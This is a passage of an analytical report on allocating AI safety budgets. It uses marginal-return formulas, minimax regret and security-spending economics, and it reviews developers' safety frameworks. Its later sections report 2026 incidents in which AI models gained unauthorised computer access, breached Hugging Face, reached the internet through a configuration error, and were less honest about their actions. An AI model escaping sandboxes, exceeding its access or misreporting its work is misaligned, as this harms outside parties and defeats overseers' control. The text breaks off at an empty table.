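Developers have since released lower figures, though these measure different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate, about 6% of its research computing, covered one week of that month. If that week was typical, applying the share to Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year gives about $356 million. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief said in September that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing from training towards safety. That figure is the amount moved rather than safety's total share, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that OpenAI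 had also given that figure for the computing added by its new monitoring.

By November the debate had moved on to how much computing developers should take away from building more capable models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a slowdown in which research on such models falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing. Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

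Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether computing for safety research should come from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers deprives them of services now. Taking it from research on more capable models delays both the better models and the point at which that research no longer needs its computing. If customers could use nearly all the computing released at that point, the delay causes a large loss, and customers should normally give up theirs first. But the more of its computing a company already spends on that research, the less a cut delays it. In Gan's model, the answer changes once that research takes about 64% of the company's computing. One developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its computing costs going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking computing from research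 on more capable models would cause the smaller loss.

Gan also finds that safety research should come early in the period of fastest progress, because knowledge gained then reduces all later danger. Early safety work paid for by customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan based these scenarios on other people's judgements of the risk, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

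## Calculating a split

A funder can calculate a split from estimates of the harm in each category and of how well spending reduces it. The calculation uses the rule that, in the best split, the last dollar spent in every funded category prevents the same amount of harm.

If the last dollar a fund spends on security prevents $3 of harm and the last dollar it spends on bias prevents $2, moving a dollar from bias to security prevents an extra $1 of harm. Because returns diminish, each move lowers the return on security and raises the return on bias, so moving money helps only until the two returns are equal. A category should get nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less harm than the last dollar elsewhere.

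Some large funders already divide money this way. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a minimum return, or "bar", that a grant should normally meet, which in global health is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. If one cause has too few grants above the bar and another has too many to fund, the foundation advises donors to move money from the first to the second until the last dollar does about as much good in each. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the same practice and how translating benefits into a single unit makes it possible. The benefits it lists are reductions in early death, illness and material deprivation. Unfair treatment and loss of privacy have no agreed value in such a unit, so the rule is harder to apply to AI risks.

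### A curve for diminishing returns

To apply the rule, a funder needs to know how quickly returns fall. A simple assumption is:

harm avoided = a × ln(1 + x/k)

Here x is the new money, k is the effective money already being spent, and ln is the natural logarithm. Effective money is the part of spending that helps with the problem, so $6 million of company spending counts as $3 million if half of it helps. The scale factor a is larger in categories where the same percentage increase in effective money prevents more harm. All amounts are in millions of dollars. If a is 6, each doubling of the effective money prevents about another $4.2 million of harm (6 × ln 2).

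Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect that, in a field with many separate problems, each tenfold increase in money achieves about as much as the one before. If a field has about as many problems that cost $100,000 to $1 million to solve as problems that cost $1 million to $10 million, the second group costs ten times as much to solve. But it brings about the same benefit if harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones.

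He warns that the curve fits badly when one discovery matters far more than all the others, and near the beginning or end of a field. Security, with its dozens of separate projects, probably fits better than predictability, which is a young field. The curve also has no upper limit, so a funder shouldn't use it for very large increases in spending.

The marginal return is the slope of the curve, a/(k + x). Setting this equal to the same value λ (lambda) in every funded category gives:

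x = a/λ − k, or zero if that is negative

The amounts must add up to the budget, so λ equals the sum of the a values divided by (the budget + the sum of the k values), counting only the funded categories.

### A $10 million public fund

The inputs in this example are invented. A real fund would use its own estimates of harm and of what spending achieves, adjusted for spillovers.

The a values for all six categories add up to 45 and the k values to 15, so λ = 45/(10 + 15) = 1.80. Privacy would get 5/1.80 − 3 = −$0.22 million. The fund can't take back money that other people have spent, so it sets privacy to zero and repeats the calculation with the other five. This gives λ = 40/(10 + 12) = 1.82, and the amounts add up to $10 million.

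| Category | a | k | Return on the first dollar (a/k) | Best split ($m) | With a $1m floor for privacy ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Misinformation and fraud | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Privacy | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Security | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Robustness | 8 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Predictability | 6 | 1 | 6.00 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
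| Harm avoided | | | | 25.5 | 25.1 |

The first dollar prevents $3 of harm in both security and bias, but security gets twice as much money because it is the larger category and its return falls more slowly. Predictability starts with the highest return but gets less than security because so little is spent on it now that each additional million lowers its return a lot.

Privacy gets nothing new because its first dollar would prevent $1.67 of harm, while the last dollar in each of the other categories prevents $1.82. The formula assumes that the $3 million already at work on privacy stays there, so the result doesn't imply that privacy is unimportant or that existing work should stop. If the fund were larger than $12 million, the returns in the other categories would fall below $1.67 and privacy would start to receive money.

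A legislature might still require the fund to spend at least $1 million on privacy, for example because people have a legal right to it. The fund would meet this floor first and then apply the formula to the remaining $9 million. Harm avoided would fall by 1.7%, from $25.55 million to $25.13 million. Raising the floor to $2 million would reduce it by 4.9%, nearly three times as much, because the second $1 million would displace more valuable work elsewhere than the first and fund less valuable work on privacy.

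### What a wrong split costs

The fund could also ignore the formula.

| Split of the $10 million | Harm avoided ($m) | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 25.5 | 100% |
| Equal split, $1.67 million each | 24.3 | 95% |
| Everything to security | 15.0 | 59% |
| Everything to predictability | 14.4 | 56% |
| Everything to robustness | 14.3 | 56% |
| Everything to misinformation and fraud | 11.7 | 46% |
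| Everything to bias | 10.8 | 42% |
| Everything to privacy | 7.3 | 29% |

An equal split does well here because small departures from the best split lose little of the benefit. The first dollar moved from security to misinformation and fraud loses almost nothing because both categories have the same marginal return at the best split, and their returns diverge only gradually as more money moves. Moving $1 million loses 1.3% of the benefit, and moving $2 million loses 5.2%, four times as much.

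Economists say such a problem has a flat payoff function. Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, points out that flat payoffs matter for risk management, precision farming and the value of research. For this fund, replacing an equal split with the best one prevents another $1.25 million of harm. An analysis paid for from the same budget would be worth doing only if it cost less than about $0.7 million.

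The equal split does less well for a small fund. A fund of $500,000 is best spent entirely on predictability, and an equal split would achieve only 68% of the benefit. The first dollar spent on predictability prevents $6 of harm, and the return falls to $4, the return on the first dollar spent on robustness, only when the whole $500,000 has been spent.

Errors in the baseline can change the split far more than they change the benefit. Company spending on security is mostly undisclosed, so the true k might be 8 instead of 4, in which case the fund should give security nothing instead of $2.60 million. If the fund kept the original split, it would still get 96% of the maximum benefit.

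The same is true of the curve's shape. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but has used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Doubling the effective money halves the marginal return on the logarithmic curve, but cuts it by only about 23% on the flatter one. With the flatter curve and the same first-dollar returns, the fund should give $6.24 million to predictability and nothing to misinformation and fraud. The original split would still keep 92% of the benefit.

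### The weight on later harms

Suppose the fund's managers decide they have undervalued predictability and triple its a from 6 to 18. They might do this because they expect more capable systems sooner or give more weight to people who will live later. Predictability's share rises from $2.30 million to $6.62 million. Robustness falls to $1.38 million, security to $1.08 million, bias to $0.54 million, and misinformation and fraud to $0.38 million, while privacy still gets nothing.

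This error would reduce the result more than the others would. The managers would get 87% of the best result if they used 6 when 18 was right, and 85% if they used 18 when 6 was right. An equal split gets only 78% when 18 is right, so it is safe only if no category is much more valuable than the rest.

Changing the weight on all three longer-horizon categories has an even larger effect. In the next table, the managers multiply the a values for security, robustness and predictability by 0.5, 1 or 2. The last two columns show harm calculated with the original values.

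| Weight on the three longer-horizon categories | New money for present harms ($m) | New money for longer-horizon problems ($m) | Present harm avoided ($m) | All harm avoided ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.84 | 3.16 | 12.3 | 22.9 |
| As estimated | 2.70 | 7.30 | 6.1 | 25.5 |
| Double | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 24.0 |

Doubling the weight leaves people facing biased decisions, fraud and privacy breaches with no new protection. The error would seem minor to someone who looked only at the total benefit, which falls by just 6% when measured with the original values.

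A fund should spend less time debating whether to give bias work $1.2 million or $1.4 million, and more time deciding how much weight to give later harms. It can run the calculation with several weights and publish the results, so readers can see which grants are good choices under every weight tested and which depend on the weight the managers chose.

### Thresholds and projects too small to work

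These results assume that every dollar achieves something. But some projects prevent no harm until they reach a minimum size. A team that watches AI agents for break-ins, for example, may be of little use if it can't afford night shifts.

If new security work in the example needs at least $3 million, the original $2.60 million achieves nothing, and the fund prevents $19.5 million of harm instead of $25.5 million. The $400,000 shortfall reduces the benefit by nearly a quarter. Raising security to $3 million with money from the other categories restores almost all of the lost benefit. Giving security nothing and dividing its money among the other categories would prevent $23.9 million of harm.

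Funders can't find these answers with the equal-return rule alone, because it compares only small changes. Moving another $100,000 into security would look worthless, although moving $400,000 would be an excellent decision. A funder who suspects a threshold should calculate one split that meets it and another that gives the category nothing, then choose the better one.

If all six categories had a $3 million threshold, the equal split would prevent no harm. Putting $3.8 million into security, $3.2 million into robustness and $3 million into predictability would still prevent $24.0 million of harm. Thresholds are therefore a good reason to fund fewer categories, or to join with other funders so that each category reaches its threshold.

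A similar problem can arise within a category. The $1.30 million for bias could pay for one strong team that audits widely used hiring products, or for thirteen grants of $100,000 that each employ a researcher for part of a year. The formula values both options equally. Before approving a split, the managers should check that they can name a workable project for each amount.

### What portfolio theory adds

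Investors face a similar problem when they divide money among shares. In *Portfolio Selection*, the paper that started modern portfolio theory, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that investors should simply maximise their expected return. In his model, the return on each dollar in a share doesn't depend on how much the investor puts in, so an investor following that rule would put everything into the share with the highest expected return. Markowitz considered this plainly wrong because sensible investors diversify.

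His alternative also counts variance, the average squared distance of a return from its expected value. A portfolio is efficient if no other has a higher expected return for the same variance, or a lower variance for the same expected return. The investor then chooses among the efficient portfolios. The public fund, by contrast, spreads its money because its returns diminish, so it would diversify even if its managers knew exactly what each grant would achieve.

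Covariance, which measures how far returns rise and fall together, is useful to AI funders because grants can fail together. Markowitz observed that sixty railway shares are less diversified than sixty shares from different industries, because railways tend to do badly at the same time. If two projects each have a 50% chance of preventing $4 million of harm and otherwise prevent none, the expected total is $4 million. There is a 25% chance that neither works if their results are independent, but that chance rises to 50% if the success of both depends entirely on whether one developer grants access to its models.

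Funders can ask about shared causes of failure without using the rest of portfolio theory, which applies poorly to AI risks. Applying it to six categories requires six expected returns, six variances and fifteen covariances. Markowitz suggested starting with past returns and adjusting them by judgement. Shares have a price history, but nobody has a comparable record of how many biased decisions or security breaches grants have prevented.

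Even with good price data, calculated portfolios often fail to beat an equal split. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, tested 14 models on seven sets of financial data. None consistently beat the equal split on data not used in its estimates, because errors in the estimates cancelled out the gains. With 25 assets, the basic model would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split, while analysts typically use 120. Gelmini (2024) replicated the study and found that the models still did not systematically beat the equal split with different amounts of past data or different holding periods. According to Palomar's *Portfolio Optimization* (2024), most practitioners combine Markowitz's basic method with rules of thumb or avoid it.

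This gives some support to equal splits when data are poor, but an equal split among AI risks depends on the choice of categories. If the fund listed misinformation and fraud separately, an equal split would give the pair two-sevenths of the money instead of one-sixth, even though the harms were the same.

Variance is also a poor measure of what a society wants to avoid. Consider one project that prevents $2 million of harm every year, and another that has a 2% chance each year of preventing a $100 million disaster and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent $2 million a year in expectation. Under Markowitz's rule, the first is better because its return never varies. A society that could not easily recover from a $100 million loss should prefer the second because, like insurance, it makes the society's losses steadier even though its own return varies.

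Coefficient Giving takes a third position and ignores the variance of an individual grant. It would accept either a near-certain return of 3,000 times the cost or a 10% chance of 30,000 times, because both have the same expected value and meet its threshold. Ignoring variance is reasonable for one grant among hundreds, but less suitable for a decision that might determine how badly a disaster harms a whole country.

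### Minimax regret

Calculating expected values and variances requires probabilities, which funders may be unable to agree on. One alternative is minimax regret. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves than the best plan for that scenario. The funder finds each plan's largest regret across all scenarios and chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

In this invented example, a funder has $10 million to divide between fraud prevention and research on controlling AI agents. AI progress may be slow or fast. For simplicity, returns don't diminish.

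| Plan | Harm avoided if progress is slow ($m) | Harm avoided if progress is fast ($m) | Largest regret ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to fraud prevention | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All to control of agents | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| $2.5 million to fraud, $7.5 million to agents | 12.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The divided plan has the smallest maximum regret, $7.5 million in either scenario. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula for this kind of choice. When options A and B each have a range of possible results and either could turn out better, the share for B is:

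(B's best − A's worst) / [(B's best − A's worst) + (A's best − B's worst)]

For control of agents, this is (50 − 20) / [(50 − 20) + (20 − 10)] = 75%. Manski argues for dividing the money because doing so limits the damage from choosing the wrong option.

Maximin, which means choosing the plan with the best worst-case result, puts everything into fraud prevention because that guarantees $20 million. Unlike minimax regret, maximising the expected benefit switches suddenly from one plan to another. It puts everything into fraud prevention if the chance of fast progress is below 25%, and everything into control of agents if it is above that. Two funders who put the chance at 20% and 30% would therefore choose opposite plans, although neither could defend such a precise figure.

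Minimax regret also avoids a problem with maximin. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a disaster scenario in which every plan does badly. Maximin would choose whichever plan does slightly better in the disaster, even if it does much worse in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives little weight to a scenario in which the choice of plan makes little difference. Planners have proposed or used the method for flood defences, waste management and decisions about climate change.

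The method's main weakness is that someone still has to choose the scenarios, and that choice can be as arbitrary as a choice of probabilities. If the funder adds a scenario in which control of agents prevents $200 million of harm, the share for control of agents rises from 75% to about 95%, however unlikely the scenario is. Anderson and Zachary show that a handful of scenarios determines the result even when planners have written dozens. For a fixed budget divided among six categories, at most six scenarios determine it.

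An option that nobody chooses can also change the answer. If the funder in the example has to pick a single project, control of agents wins, with a maximum regret of $10 million against $30 million for fraud prevention. Suppose someone then proposes repairing older software, which would prevent $45 million of harm if progress is slow and none if it is fast. This raises the best possible result under slow progress, so the maximum regret for control of agents rises to $35 million. Fraud prevention now wins because its maximum regret is still $30 million, while that of software repair is $50 million. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public money could exploit this by submitting proposals they don't expect to win.

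One of their suggestions is to limit the probabilities without fixing them exactly. Planners could agree, for example, that an extreme scenario is less likely than the main one it is based on. In the two-project example with divided funding, a funder who puts the chance of fast progress between 10% and 40% should keep the 75% share for control of agents. A funder who is sure the chance is between 5% and 20% should put everything into fraud prevention. A rough range can therefore be enough to set the split, because the funder only has to decide whether 25% is plausible.

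Gan applies minimax regret to a related decision, where a regulator must fix the share of computing for safety research before knowing how well that research will work. Among the fixed shares he tests, committing early does little harm unless the research also makes AI systems more capable. As with the public fund, a reasonable share can do well without being exactly right, but this depends on the model's assumptions about what the money achieves.

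### Whether a recommended split exists

No well-sourced recommendation for dividing money among these six categories seems to exist. The best-known figures, Bengio and colleagues' third of AI research budgets and OpenAI's 20% of computing, are totals with no breakdown by category. A percentage from a machine-written wiki page isn't a well-sourced recommendation unless it comes with data and a method that a reader can check.

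A credible recommendation would have to state its baseline, its estimates of what spending achieves, and how much weight it gives later harms. It would also need a date, because the best split changes as others spend. If another donor gave $3 million to predictability, raising its k from 1 to 4, the public fund's best contribution to that category would fall from $2.30 million to zero.

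## Setting and revising a company's budget

The public fund in the last example could choose freely among the six categories. A company has less freedom, because it already uses particular AI systems and particular laws apply to them.

Two frameworks describe how to organise the work. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, has four parts. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and keeping a list of systems, "map" means working out whom each system affects, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding which risks to reduce. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, describes a management system that outside auditors can certify. A company that follows it must assess risks to itself and effects on individuals and society, justify in writing each safeguard it adopts or leaves out, audit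 itself, and have senior managers review the results at planned intervals. Neither document specifies how much to spend or how to divide it, so a company has to work out both itself.

### A procedure for a firm that uses AI

Suppose a European bank has $2 million to spend on AI risks next year. It begins by listing its systems: a lending model, a fraud detector, a customer chatbot, a programming assistant, and a supplier's software for screening job applications. The list should also include tools that staff have adopted without asking.

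Each entry needs an owner. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These may be different parties. Only the supplier can retrain the screening software, but the bank also has duties to its applicants. The bank therefore needs money to test the software and a contract that obliges the supplier to fix any problems the tests find.

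The bank pays for its legal duties next. In the European Union, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. From December 2027, the bank must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the systems, have trained people oversee them, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such systems. Before it first uses a high-risk system to score people's credit, it must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights. For a large company, the fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

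During the postponement, the bank must still comply with the Act's bans on certain practices, which have applied since February 2025, and with data-protection and equality law, which cover lending and hiring. Some preparation, such as collecting enough decisions to test for bias, takes months, so the money for it belongs in the 2027 budget.

Suppose the legal duties cost $700,000 and the bank keeps $200,000 in reserve. It has $1.1 million left for other projects, which it ranks by how much loss each dollar prevents. These figures are invented.

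| Project | Cost | Expected loss now | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the customer records the chatbot can read (privacy) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Call customers back before large transfers (fraud) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Test the fraud detector on new kinds of scam (robustness) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Review the programming assistant's least certain work (predictability) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
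| Hire attackers for a second test each year (security) | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

The first four projects use the whole $1.1 million and prevent $2.45 million of loss. If the bank started with the largest expected loss instead, it would buy the second attack test and the call-backs and have money left only for the chatbot project, preventing $1.9 million of loss. Security is the bank's largest risk, but the first attack test has already found the faults that were easy to find, and the second would cost more than it would save.

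The bank has to weigh the reserve against these projects too. If it spent the reserve's $200,000 on more work as good as the fourth project, it would prevent $300,000 of loss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new problem will appear during the year, and that spending $200,000 on it immediately would prevent $1.5 million of loss. The reserve is then worth $450,000 a year on average, even if the money prevents no loss in years without a new problem. The budget should name the person who can release the money, because it won't arrive in time if three committees have to approve it.

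Finally, the bank schedules reviews of the split, such as a short check every quarter and a full calculation once a year. Some events should prompt an earlier review. For example, if the bank lets the chatbot move money, the estimates behind the first row of the table are immediately out of date.

### The 37% limit on security spending

A simple result from economics helps a company judge whether a security budget is too large. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb consider a firm that wants to maximise:

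net benefit = (chance of a breach before spending − chance after spending) × loss − spending

Two common classes of curve describe how security spending lowers the chance of a breach. If v is the chance of a breach without the new spending, z is the amount spent, and α and β measure how effective the spending is, the chance after spending is v/(αz + 1)^β in the first class and v^(αz + 1) in the second. In both, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the new spending.

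Suppose a firm faces a 20% chance of a $10 million loss. Its expected loss is $2 million, so it should spend at most about $0.74 million, and often less. The table uses the second class of curve, in which every extra $100,000 lowers the remaining chance of a loss by the same percentage.

| Loss that the first dollar prevents | Best spending ($m) | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 or less | 0 | 20% |
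| $1.50 | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| $2.72 | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| $10.00 | 0.46 | 2.0% |

Spending peaks in the third row, where protection works moderately well. If protection works badly, the firm should buy little of it, and if it works very well, a small amount removes most of the risk.

The limit doesn't hold for every curve. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best spending can exceed 37% of the expected loss and even approach all of it. The simplest case is a threshold below which spending has no effect. If a $1.5 million system is the least expensive one that works, and it cuts the chance of a $10 million breach from 20% to 1%, the firm spends 75% of its $2 million expected loss to prevent $1.9 million of it. The model also treats a $10 million loss as ten times as bad as a $1 million loss, but a firm that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million has reason to spend more.

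A manager who asks for $1.5 million to address this risk should therefore be able to name the threshold or the threat of bankruptcy that justifies the request. But the 37% is a share of the losses the firm counts, which are usually only its own.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose the bank's lending model refuses loans to 400 creditworthy people from one ethnic group each year. The bank loses the profit on each loan. The applicants lose more, because they borrow elsewhere at higher rates or give up on buying a home or starting a business. A correction that costs $500,000 a year would prevent 80% of these refusals.

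| | Bank | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per wrongful refusal | $600 | $5,000 |
| Loss from 400 refusals | $240,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Loss that the correction prevents | $192,000 | $1,600,000 |

The correction prevents $3.58 of loss per dollar spent if everyone's losses count, which would put it second in the bank's ranking. If only the bank's own losses count, it prevents 38 cents per dollar and comes last. Because the applicants' losses are an externality, a careful manager could reject the correction without making an arithmetic error.

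Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model in 2015 to include harm to others. They found that counting this harm raises the best level of security spending by at most 37% of the harm. As a rough guide, the spending limit for the lending model is about $88,000 if the bank counts only its own losses and $824,000 if it counts everyone's.

Liability can close part of the gap. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a court or regulator will find discrimination, and that the case will cost the bank $4 million. If the correction lowers that chance to 2%, it saves the bank another $320,000 a year, bringing the total saving to $512,000, just above the cost. If the chance starts at 5% and falls by the same proportion, the total is only $352,000, and the bank has no financial reason to act. The correction pays for itself if the yearly chance is above about 9.6%. Better enforcement and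 larger penalties would both help, but the law can cap penalties. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, although victims can also claim their actual losses.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken this incentive. If an insurer covers the $4 million for a fixed premium, the correction no longer saves the bank $320,000, and the bank is better off not correcting the model. If the insurer instead takes $320,000 off the premium of banks that correct and test their models, the incentive returns. Many countries restrict insurance against regulatory fines, partly because it can weaken the incentive to prevent violations.

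A company can also avoid the problem by recording two totals for each project, one for its own losses and one for everyone's. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires it to consider outsiders in its impact assessment. The directors may still refuse to pay for the correction, but they will know that refusing costs applicants $1.6 million a year.

### Which risks frontier developers track

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for. These lists affect budgets because developers need to test each ability before a major release and add safeguards if a model reaches a set level of it.

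OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), persuasion, and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

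In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria and that many of the challenges it poses needed solutions across society. The company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Security is the only one of the six categories named among the tracked risks. Most bias, fraud and privacy loss consists of many smaller harms, which the definition of "severe" excludes. OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe harms, so an untracked category can still receive money, but it does not get a test that can delay a release.

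This mattered for persuasion because OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the old policy barred OpenAI from releasing a model above that level. It quotes Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, calling the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said the change ignored vulnerable people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a danger in companies dropping risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

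In defense of the decision, an unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Hackenburg and colleagues have since weakened the first point by measuring persuasion in controlled experiments, though these took thousands of participants. The second point is stronger, because a persuasive model can also talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

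Critics also dispute whether the harm is reversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that a company can wait to deal with harms it can still repair later, but argues that persuasion might be impossible to stop once it started. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support OpenAI, since most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, but an election result stands for years even if voters change their minds the following month.

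Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical level for "harmful manipulation", where people could misuse a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. They said the addition built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. A representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a before-and-after comparison similar to the one Hackenburg and colleagues used.

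The difference between the companies is now smaller. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its threshold is also much lower and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But while OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks and sets levels for them, it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory.

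In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The same objection applies to OpenAI's choice of criteria. When a developer decides which risks count as severe, it also determines which tests it has to pay for.

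### How developers moved staff and computing in 2026

Anthropic made its largest known transfer of staff before that summer's incidents came to light. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-funded attackers, and its staff were using far more AI agents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted at Anthropic. Some researchers also switched to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features.

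Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months and each cost $500,000 to $1 million a year, their time was worth $19 million to $38 million, not counting the cost of delayed products.

The effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems but largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during those evaluations. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then paused outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

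OpenAI made its August changes because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early results for a model called Astra, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 7 August, the company had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run.

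Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into more secure environments first, while many other projects waited. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause at the time.

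OpenAI stopped work again after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that Astra was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

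By November OpenAI had made some of these emergency measures routine. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It accepts that this slows releases. Anthropic announced a delay to its next model the same month, which suggests that both companies now treat lost time as part of the safety budget.

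### Sound updating or reaction to the latest event

One incident can justify a large change if the company knew little beforehand. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its test environments are sound. It estimates the yearly chance of an escape at 5% if they are sound and 50% if they are flawed, so its overall estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. After one escape, the probability that the environments are flawed rises to 71%, and the estimated chance of an escape in the next year rises to 37%. By contrast, a bank that handles 200 fraud cases a month learns almost nothing from one more, even if it makes the news.

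OpenAI's staff gave different accounts of why it made the changes. The company said they were not solely a response to the break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had always planned to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. But Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

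The Astra results support Altman's account. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already committed to halting development of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so tighter controls would have made sense even without the break-in. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and the company transferred large amounts of money and staff only after outsiders had been harmed. This looks more like a late response than an overreaction.

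Later events also give some evidence that the spending helped against more than a repeat of the July incident. The September escape used a different weakness, and the new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence, because the company already knew what it was looking for. However, the isolation that OpenAI had paid to strengthen in August still failed in September.

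Anthropic's April transfer was better timed but too narrow. The company would have needed to include outside evaluators on its list of systems, just as the bank needs to include its supplier's screening software on its own list.

Companies can reduce both delay and overreaction by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a budget review. Each trigger needs an action and a condition for ending that action, as Anthropic's transfer had.

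| Trigger | Action | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
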